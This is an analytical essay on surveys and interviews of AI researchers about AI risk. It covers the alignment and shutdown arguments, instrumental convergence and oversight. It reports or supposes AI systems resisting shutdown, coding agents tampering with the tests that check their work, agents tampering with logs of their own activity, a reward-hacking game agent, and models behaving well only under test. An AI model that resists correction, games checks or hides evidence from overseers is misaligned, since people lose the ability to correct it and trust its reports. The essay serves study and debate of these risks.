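Field's 111 respondents included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. All had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in the area for at least a year. Only 87 reached the final third of the survey, so some results come from fewer than 111 people.

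Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Each set ranged from widely known terms to highly specialized ones.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods for fitting programs to data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
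| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Models in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbors in a network | 41% |
| The AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
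| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different final goals share some intermediate ones | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

At least 37% of respondents to Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% had, and people often repeat that figure. The five possible answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The 21% are those who chose one of the last two, and another 16% chose "know a little". The paper combines the two lowest answers, so it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining 63% had also heard of it.

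These ratings are also self-reported. Respondents didn't have to define any terms, and the list contained no invented term to catch people who overstate their knowledge. "Alignment" is especially ambiguous. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that subfields use it with different motivations and scope. In Field's survey, 47% of respondents said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but some may have been thinking of how to make a chatbot follow instructions.

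People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimization is roughly what most people do when they train a model, yet 43% of these respondents recognized the term barely or not at all. So the 63% figure for instrumental convergence is good evidence that the phrase is not widely known outside AI safety, but much weaker evidence that researchers have never thought about the idea.

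### Agreement without the vocabulary

To write the statements about AI risk, Field transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

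| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
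| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

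About half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Even if everyone in that 37% expected these drives, at least another 14% of respondents must have expected them while knowing no more than the name of the concept. Similarly, the neuroscientist Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment but accepted the argument for it.

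The statement about drives differs slightly from instrumental convergence. The AI chief executive in Gates's story avoids shutdown without a drive to survive, so a careful reader could accept that story and still reject the word "spontaneously". That may be why safety researchers, who presumably know the argument best, averaged only 0.36 points higher than academics on this statement. The two groups differed far more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system.

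The safety researchers' averages need to be read with some caution because they probably come from only seven people. All nine averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7 rounded, for example).

In the survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the result most favorable to the view that the arguments are obvious. But 43% said such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Those people may think the risks deserve some concern but get too much attention. It is also easy to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophes without having any particular view of how one would happen.

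### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Answers to some of the statements tended to go together, and Field described two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, tend to expect it to have self-preservation drives and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

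Respondents who held the two views also tended to differ on when to build AGI. Of all respondents, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Those who answered "soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who answered "never" averaged 1.8, though the second average comes from only a handful of people.

These worldviews help explain how people on both sides can find their own position obvious. Someone who thinks of AI as software will see no more reason for it to resist being switched off than for a spreadsheet to resist, while someone who thinks of it as a planner that can predict what people will do will expect it to take the off switch into account. Each conclusion follows easily from its starting point, so repeating it is unlikely to persuade anyone who starts from the other one. One of Field's respondents objected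 to the view of AI as a planner, writing that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

However, the analysis grouped statements, not people. Field connected two statements with a line when their correlation was stronger than 0.25. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) A gradual range of opinion, with most people in the middle, would produce the same pattern as two opposing camps. The 20% or more who thought the risks were overstated but still worth researchers' concern do not fit neatly into either camp.

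### Whether skepticism comes from unfamiliarity

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think people can always turn AIs off (a correlation of −0.30), that the risks are overstated (−0.23), or that future AIs will be mere tools (−0.19). They were slightly more likely to expect self-preservation drives (0.17) and to think researchers should be concerned (0.09). All five correlations are in the direction we would expect if learning the arguments made people more worried.

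None of these correlations is strong. A correlation of −0.30 means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Field marked the first four as statistically significant, but with 111 people a correlation needs to reach about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.17 falls short. Other figures in his appendix imply that only about 80 people answered both questions, which would raise the minimum to about 0.22, and only the first two correlations would then be significant.

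Another result counts against the idea that unfamiliarity causes skepticism. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the most basic of the four safety terms, had almost no relationship with beliefs about AI risk. Its correlation with thinking that researchers should be concerned was −0.06. If skeptics only needed to learn the basic argument, the effect should have been clearest here, although the vagueness of "alignment" may have hidden it.

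In the other result, people who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as large as the strongest one for instrumental convergence. People with a particular training are probably more familiar with the term and have other reasons to doubt that AGI is close, so the correlation doesn't show that learning about Markov random fields makes people worry less. The correlations for instrumental convergence could have a similar explanation.

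The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the same fellowship program as Field, may also have strengthened the pattern. Their work requires them to know the vocabulary, and most of them presumably chose that work because they were already worried about AI risk. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. If 20 of the people who answered knew the term, 15% is three people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was only 1.29. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 18.

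Some gap would probably remain, but worry could also cause familiarity. A researcher who is already uneasy about AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than one who thinks the subject is silly. A survey that measures worry and familiarity at the same time cannot distinguish this from the effect Field proposed.

### What happened when researchers read an argument

The reading experiment could have separated the two explanations, since chance determined who read what. Field assigned each respondent one of these:

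- An excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine", in which Russell summarizes his worries about alignment.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the control.

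Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The four readings had similar effects, although respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

If skeptics were skeptical only because they had never encountered the argument, Russell's excerpt should have made them more concerned. Field took the small effect as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, and wondered whether people were being defensive. That fits poorly with his suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the skepticism. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter, because its 87 participants were divided among four readings, with about 22 in each group. If a quarter of Russell's readers had moved one point toward concern, that would have been only five or six people. The excerpts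 also took less than five minutes to read, so people who had read one could still be unfamiliar with the literature.

Some of the written comments came from people who had understood a reading and disagreed with it. One person complained that the reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating a trend, because doing the same for computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Learning more of the vocabulary would not resolve either objection.

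### What language researchers thought, and what they thought colleagues thought

A researcher may also find an argument plausible but wrongly assume that colleagues would laugh at it. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested for this kind of mistake among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They analyzed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who had done so.

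Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side, for example by calling the question ill-posed. At the end of each section, they predicted what share of the field would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The researchers averaged these predictions using the midpoint of each range.

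The predictions did cover the statement about catastrophe.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large-scale models is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
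| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Researchers thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, when only about a sixth did. But their average prediction of how many colleagues were worried about catastrophe was almost exactly right, so the survey gives no sign that a large group of worried researchers were keeping quiet because they thought they were alone.

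But an accurate average can hide many inaccurate guesses. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers choose 0–20%, 15 choose 40–60% and 35 choose 60–80%. The average prediction is 37%, but nobody chose the correct range, 20–40%. Three of the average predictions in the table are also within a point of each other, as we would expect if many people were unsure and guessed near the middle. In the 2022 preprint, Michael and colleagues reported that respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, while those who felt only slightly confident were off by 18.5.

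The 36% is the share of these researchers who thought it plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is not the same as thinking it likely. Of all respondents, 23% thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that the future impact of NLP research would be good. Some people who disagreed with the statement said they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war, so the 36% probably understates how many were seriously worried about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose the data, the design and where to use the system.

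Agreement did not require any of the basic arguments either. If a faulty AI warning system led a government to launch its missiles, that would count as a catastrophe caused by an AI decision, even if the system had no goals and was not very capable. Michael and colleagues found that belief in catastrophe tended to occur together with the views that much NLP research is of dubious scientific value and that its future impact will not be good. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were also more likely to agree, which the researchers thought might reflect the harm that technology already does to these groups. Many of those who agreed may have been worried about people using unreliable systems carelessly.

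The same analysis suggests that AI researchers may not divide into two camps. The strongest pattern, which separated enthusiasts for scaling from skeptics, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in respondents' answers and backgrounds. Michael and colleagues concluded that sorting people into a few opposing groups would miss a lot of disagreement within each group. They asked about many subjects besides risk, so Field's narrower set of statements might still divide people more clearly.

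They also advised their colleagues that some researchers think AGI is obviously coming soon and others think the concept is obviously ill-defined, so a writer who takes either view for granted will lose much of the audience.

### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated either test with machine learning researchers since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) is the nearest recent equivalent to Field's reading experiment, but it surveyed the audience of a public event. The paper also shows why results from one group may not carry over to another. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates.

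The most relevant new evidence on what colleagues believe about each other is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. It asks the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A shared belief becomes common knowledge only when each person also knows that the others hold it, and a public list of names can create that knowledge among people who were privately worried. But nobody asked these employees beforehand how many of their colleagues they expected to sign, so the petition does not show whether they had underestimated how many shared their views.

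## Long interviews about misaligned goals and resistance to shutdown

Field based his nine statements on conversations that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates spoke to each researcher over Zoom, usually for 40 to 60 minutes, explained the alignment argument and instrumental convergence, and asked for a response. The researchers could ask what a question meant, object, hear a reply and object again. In a survey, respondents who think a question is confused can only pick the least bad answer.

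Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, according to the project's website, *Interviews*, and found the other five through recommendations. Most of the 97 were early in their careers. The group's median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

Gates recalled that the response rate to the emailed invitations was usually below 5%, and thought this had tilted the sample toward friendly, sociable people who liked discussing their work or wanted the payment. But the invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. Skeptics like Thomas Dietterich, who declined the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions about extinction, would not have had that reason to decline an interview with Gates.

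### What the researchers heard

Gates began with the story of the AI chief executive, then asked about the argument that highly intelligent AI systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that "this is dangerous". After the part of the story about the one-page memo, Gates asked about a second argument, which applies instrumental convergence to shutdown. It holds that highly intelligent systems "will have an incentive to behave in ways to ensure that ...", and that "this is dangerous". Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* gives both arguments in these words.

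In *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, a talk to computer scientists that June, Gates (2022) used an example to show how the two arguments are connected. Designers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, the program steered the boat in circles in a corner of the course to collect bonus items that kept reappearing there.

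The natural response is that the designers can notice the mistake, fix the reward and try again. Gates answered with the shutdown argument. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop people from correcting that goal, so the designers may get only one attempt. Someone who accepts the alignment argument but rejects the shutdown argument can reasonably treat misaligned goals as a routine engineering problem.

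### Valid, invalid or both

Over half the researchers accepted each argument at some point in the conversation. Over half also rejected each one.

| | Alignment argument | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Did both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

The last row follows from the others. For the alignment argument, 55 and 58 add up to 113, 18 more than the number of people who responded, so at least 18 must be in both groups. The same calculation for the shutdown argument gives a minimum of 15 (55 + 51 − 91).

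Some of these people may have changed their minds as they talked. Others probably accepted only the easier half of the alignment argument and doubted the danger, since a common objection was that alignment does not need to be perfect.

Most researchers did not find the alignment argument obvious, since many called it invalid within an hour of hearing it. At most 37 of the 95 accepted it without also rejecting it, and at most 40 of the 91 did so for the shutdown argument. But researchers did not find the arguments obviously wrong either, because most accepted each one at least once after a few minutes of explanation.

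In Gates's interviews, 58% accepted the alignment argument at some point, well below the 86% who told AI Impacts in 2023 that Russell's argument points to an important problem. Gates's question was harder to agree with, because saying yes also meant accepting the claim about danger. ChatGPT was also released between the two studies and may have changed some minds.

Accepting one argument did not guarantee accepting the other. Among the academics who responded to both, 44% accepted both. If people had judged the two independently, about 35% of the whole sample would have accepted both. The answers were therefore related, but less closely than one might expect, since the two arguments usually appear together.

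All these counts depend on how someone interpreted a conversation. A remark like "Sure, but we'd never build that" could count as valid, invalid or both. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang assigned most of the tags, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections, but nobody checked all of them. The tagging was also not blinded, so what Huang knew about an interviewee could affect how an ambiguous remark was tagged.

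The interviewer may also have affected the responses. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates suggests that an interviewee's relationship with the interviewer affects how open they are, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates comes across as friendly, and people find it harder to tell a friendly person that their argument is wrong.

### The main objections and the replies to them

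The broadest objection was that researchers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI. Companies want products that do what customers ask, and they already repair the ones that don't. Gates's reply about having a single attempt answers this objection only for someone who accepts the shutdown argument. Gates also doubted that companies had enough economic incentive to get hard-to-specify human values right, and said that the alignment community was growing more slowly than the community making AI more capable.

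Some people who know the arguments very well share this objection. A special edition of the Alignment Newsletter summarizes conversations that AI Impacts held with four researchers, including the newsletter's author. They expected safety to be solved "by default", found the traditional arguments relatively unconvincing, and thought sudden jumps in AI progress unlikely. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically different goals from humanity's by default. Wiblin noted that most people working on AI safety disagree. Shah still describes normal development as difficult, because a company has to produce a single model that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints, and a change meant to make it safer can violate several constraints that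 nobody was thinking about.

Other interviewees argued that misaligned AI might be no worse than misaligned humans, since society has survived employees, politicians and companies whose goals conflict with everyone else's. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* said that corporations and governments already abuse people around the world, and thought the real question was what values such systems should serve.

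AI might be different because, as Gates says in the talk, an AI system could copy itself far more easily than a person can, earn money online, buy more computing power and improve its own code. A dishonest accountant cannot hire a thousand duplicates who share the same plan. However, this reply works best if one system has no serious rivals. Many systems of similar ability with different goals might restrain one another much as people do, but only if they were truly independent, which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were not.

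Interviewees also expected testing to catch dangerous behavior before release. The usual reply is that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give a system enough power to kill its developers or resist correction and see what it does. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers have to align a system before it has that power, and that the alignment then has to hold afterward, in conditions they could never fully test. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

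By 2025, at least one frontier lab was making much the same point about its own work. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic considered a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoided them in the lab. It asked whether the model was behaving well "for the right reason" and what else it would take to feel comfortable deploying it widely. Anthropic also published a post saying that researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they had succeeded. Recent models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes their good behavior harder to interpret. Tests still expose many failures that developers then reduce, so the objection is right about a large class of problems. It is weakest for a system that behaves well only while it has no opportunity to misbehave.

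A common objection to both arguments was that designers would not write an objective with such consequences. The neuroscientist thought it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell an AI chief executive to maximize profit instead of people's happiness. But happiness is also hard to turn into a formula. A program that maximized employees' scores on a happiness survey might fire everyone who gave a low score. The neuroscientist then conceded that even a better objective could go wrong in a great many ways. Other interviewees may have called an argument both valid and invalid because they also saw both the objection and the reply to it.

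The objection has also aged oddly, because developers rarely write down the whole objective of a modern system. They train a language model on a vast amount of text, then use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards behavior they want more of. Whatever goals the model has come out of that process. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits three ways it could produce bad ones, with the author's estimates from two years earlier of the chance that each would be catastrophic:

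- Training on more and more text could be enough to cause misalignment by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning could accidentally favor a misaligned persona that the model had learned from text (10–15%).
- Rewarding results on long tasks that influence the world could select for systems that seek resources and power, since both help with many such tasks (20–25%).

Any of these can happen without anyone choosing a foolish objective. Skeptics respond that language models learn to reason in human terms, and will let people correct their goals if developers teach them to. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both sides. Current models capture the meaning of an instruction such as "don't exploit people" far better than any formula from 2022 could have. But some coding agents have also learned to tamper with the tests that check their work instead of solving the problem, which closely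 resembles what the boat did.

The remaining objection, raised mostly against the shutdown argument, was that humans or other AI systems would oversee the AI. Barnett makes the best case for this in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He argues that judging an action is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell when a system slightly smarter than they are does something bad, and adjust its rewards accordingly. That system can then help them align a smarter one, and so on.

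This is plausible when the judge can see everything that matters. A mathematician can check a proof they could never have found. The memo in Gates's story is harder to judge, because every sentence in it may be true and the problem is what the system left out. Oversight therefore depends on evidence the system does not control. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity, which are the kind of evidence an overseer would want.

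Some people were unmoved for non-technical reasons. Seventeen said they were more concerned about misuse of AI, and 11, like the neuroscientist, thought the risk was less dangerous than others humanity faces.

### Who accepted the arguments

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analyzed the interviews together, compared subfields using the researchers' websites and Google Scholar profiles. Some researchers belonged to several.

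| Subfield | People | Accepted the alignment argument | Accepted the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical inference | 9 | 88% | 78% |
| Safety-related work, including privacy, fairness and interpretability | 17 | 82% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 65% | 68% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 43% | 53% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 42% | 55% |

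With groups this small, one person can shift a percentage by several points. Group membership is also uncertain. When the analysts sorted people by how they had described their work in the interview, acceptance of the alignment argument among deep learning researchers fell from 65% to 45%. Gates wrote that the field analyses "were chaotic and should not be trusted".

Some of the pattern holds under both ways of sorting. Vision and language researchers were more doubtful about the alignment argument than people in reinforcement learning and safety-related work. This makes some sense, because reinforcement learning researchers spend much of their time choosing rewards and then watching programs exploit them.

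Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Those who accepted both also tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. The analysts tested many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests, so a few strong correlations would have turned up by chance. Still, there is no sign in the interviews that the most successful researchers were the ones dismissing the arguments.

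Belief in AGI was more clearly linked to concern about AI risk. Gates found that expecting AGI was "approximately a prerequisite" for that concern, although many interviewees expected it and still rejected the arguments. About 75% of all interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually, and 22% thought it never would, most often because they could not see how the AI of the time would lead to it. Of those who thought it would happen, 32% gave a date within 50 years and 40% said 50 to 200 years. Many of the interviewees probably expect AGI sooner now, which would remove one obstacle to accepting the arguments but would not answer the five objections.

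The interviews also help test Field's suggestion that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates noted that those who had heard of alignment could not necessarily define it. One reader of the transcripts commented that many AI researchers were well aware of the arguments. Gates replied that most of those from the conference sample had not heard of alignment or thought much about the future more than 50 years ahead.

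Among the people who had not heard of the field that studies alignment, thirty, or a little over half, accepted the alignment argument. Among those who had, a little under two thirds accepted it. The gap is in the direction Field would expect, but it is small and, like his survey, leaves cause and effect unclear. Knowing that a researcher is unfamiliar with the term is little help in predicting how they will respond when somebody explains the idea.

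### What stayed with them

Near the end of 58 of the interviews, Gates learned whether the researcher had changed their mind about anything. Twenty-four (41%) said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to change their minds. If none of the other 39 changed their minds, the share in the full sample would be 25%. The neuroscientist said no, and added that interviews rarely had that effect.

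In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action at work. These shares are high for a single conversation with a stranger, but the question did not cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction. Someone who became more confident that the arguments were wrong could truthfully have answered yes.

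About 60% of the people whom the alignment argument had not persuaded reported lasting effects, compared with 45% of those who had called it valid. The second group may have had less to change, or the skeptics may have enjoyed having a new argument to dispute.

Accepting the argument did not always mean wanting to work on the problem either. Gates asked 55 people, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would need to learn more or want a more specific research question or incentives. Those who declined said they had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. Among the 50 who had also judged the alignment argument, 68% of those who accepted it declined, as did 69% of those who rejected it.

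That near tie is partly an artifact of who was asked. Gates often skipped this question with people who rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration, so the rejecters who did answer were probably more sympathetic than most. In the follow-up, none of the 13 people who had expressed interest in working on alignment reported taking new action at work. The 12 people who did report new action had all either declined to work on alignment or never answered the question. The numbers are small, so this pattern may mean nothing, but expressing interest in an interview did not predict action.

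### Later conversations

Few later projects have, like Gates, put specific arguments to researchers chosen without regard to their views. *Let's Talk AI* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025) draws on conversations with over 30 AI experts, but these ranged across the nature, potential and future of AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects 17 interviews with people in AI safety and, by design, leaves out the details of particular arguments. The interviews for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022) covered the arguments in detail, but only with people in the effective altruism movement who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought AI safety overrated. These interviews are useful for finding objections, but not for estimating how many people hold them.

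The blog post *AI Safety* is a rare account of one of these conversations by the person interviewed. In 2024 its author, a researcher who had barely encountered the arguments for existential risk, answered a public invitation from Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers who wanted to talk to skeptics. The author liked the format and agreed with Ladish and Tyre's description of current AI, but remained skeptical.

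The reasons differ from most of those in Gates's interviews. The author doubts that AI could greatly outperform groups of people such as teams and corporations, but does not dispute that a system could have the wrong goal or resist being switched off. Groups lose a lot of effort to coordination, and the author expects AI systems to have the same trouble, though shared memories and faster communication might help them. The author later read *AGI safety from first principles*, an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo, and found it even-handed but questioned two of its claims. Ngo thinks it is difficult to deny that superintelligent AI is possible in principle, since human brains have limits that AI would largely escape. The author replies that this is not "at all obvious", because those limits may not be what holds people back. Somebody who could think 100 times faster would presumably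 be more capable, but it is unclear by how much.

These are fair objections to the step from capable AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, and Grace raised a similar one about individual intelligence. The author also had doubts because they thought the arguments relied on AI having an alien kind of consciousness, which is hard to imagine. This was a misunderstanding, since Russell's version applies to machines whether or not they are conscious. One conversation had not cleared this up, even with two specialists and a willing listener.

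The author also admits to having barely thought about the philosophical issues, and says this makes the consensus among apparent experts important. Many busy researchers must be in the same position. If they wait to see what their colleagues think, a field can stay skeptical for a long time even though few of its members have examined the arguments.

For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts instead interviewed people who were already worried. The interviewers contacted researchers they knew, or knew of, at labs, safety organizations and universities, and asked what evidence they found most convincing. All the interviewees spent at least some of their working time on reducing the risk. AI Impacts warns that this makes them experts on the evidence but also gives them an incentive to interpret it as stronger than it is. Because of that incentive, their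 doubts about the evidence are more informative than their worries.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* (2023), he called the case that AI will become very powerful strong, but the evidence for misalignment "much more uncertain". He saw plenty of systems whose learned goal matched the intended one in training but differed from it later. He thought these failures were easy to explain, though, and that more training data could probably fix many of them. He knew of no empirical evidence that existing models sought power, and attributed only about half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment.

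Hilton's point about power-seeking needs updating, since the break-in by OpenAI's agents is much closer to what instrumental convergence predicts than anything he could have cited in 2023. But this is a single incident, and his broader uncertainty about whether such failures will carry over to far more capable systems is still reasonable.

An anonymous associate professor who had worked on alignment at a major AI lab was far more pessimistic. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the researcher gives a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment, but barely relies on the arguments that Gates presented. The researcher expects competition to eventually turn humanity's descendants into something alien, with or without AI, and thinks AI will make this happen much faster. The only stable alternative the researcher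 sees is a permanent totalitarian state that locks in one set of values.

The researcher also concedes that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than governments usually require before adopting expensive policies, and calls this the best objection smart people raise. Asked what protects against being fooled by a bad argument, the researcher mentions a good record of calibration, the poor quality of the counterarguments, and the number of accomplished people who share the belief. The skeptic of 2024 had also looked to accomplished people for guidance, but came away unconvinced.

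## Interviews and surveys about AI that improves AI

Gates's interviews focused on misaligned goals and resistance to shutdown. Researchers' opinions about recursive self-improvement have a longer history and seem to have changed more. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. In a 2025 interview study, 20 of 25 researchers ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

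### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel in 2008 to consider the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, who declined the AI Impacts survey 14 years later. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering.

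One of the three subgroups of the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures looked at popular hopes and fears about AI and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable, and shifting attention to shorter-term challenges.

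Horvitz and Selman, who co-chaired the panel, say little about the reasons for this skepticism. The slow pace of research was probably one, since they note that AI scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists also wanted more work on defining "intelligence explosion" and distinguishing its possible forms, to help show how likely each one was. This weakens the case for the plan to reassure the public, because a panel still unsure what the term covered had limited grounds for confidence that every version was unlikely.

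In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides, Selman says that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He thinks the main reason was that machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply information about the surroundings, but robots could not really see or hear. Once they could, many of the older techniques became useful in the real world. Selman adds that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had given up on the neural networks behind it.

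This is one person's impression, but none of the reasons he gives is a new argument. Good's reasoning did not change between 2009 and 2014, but the machines it described had begun to seem closer. The panel was probably skeptical largely because of the state of the technology in 2009, so its skepticism is weak evidence that the panelists saw a flaw in the logic.

### Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the community blog LessWrong, emailed researchers a list of questions about AI risk and published the replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the project to 2011–2013, and LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 interviewees. Most were computer scientists, but they also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

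In one question, Kruel asked people to imagine an AI roughly as capable as a human professional in science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He then asked how likely it was to modify itself to become vastly superhuman within hours, within days or in under five years.

The answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Pat Hayes, known for his work on representing knowledge in computers, gave 0%. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave 1% for the five-year version. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave 5% for hours, 50% for days and 90% for five years.

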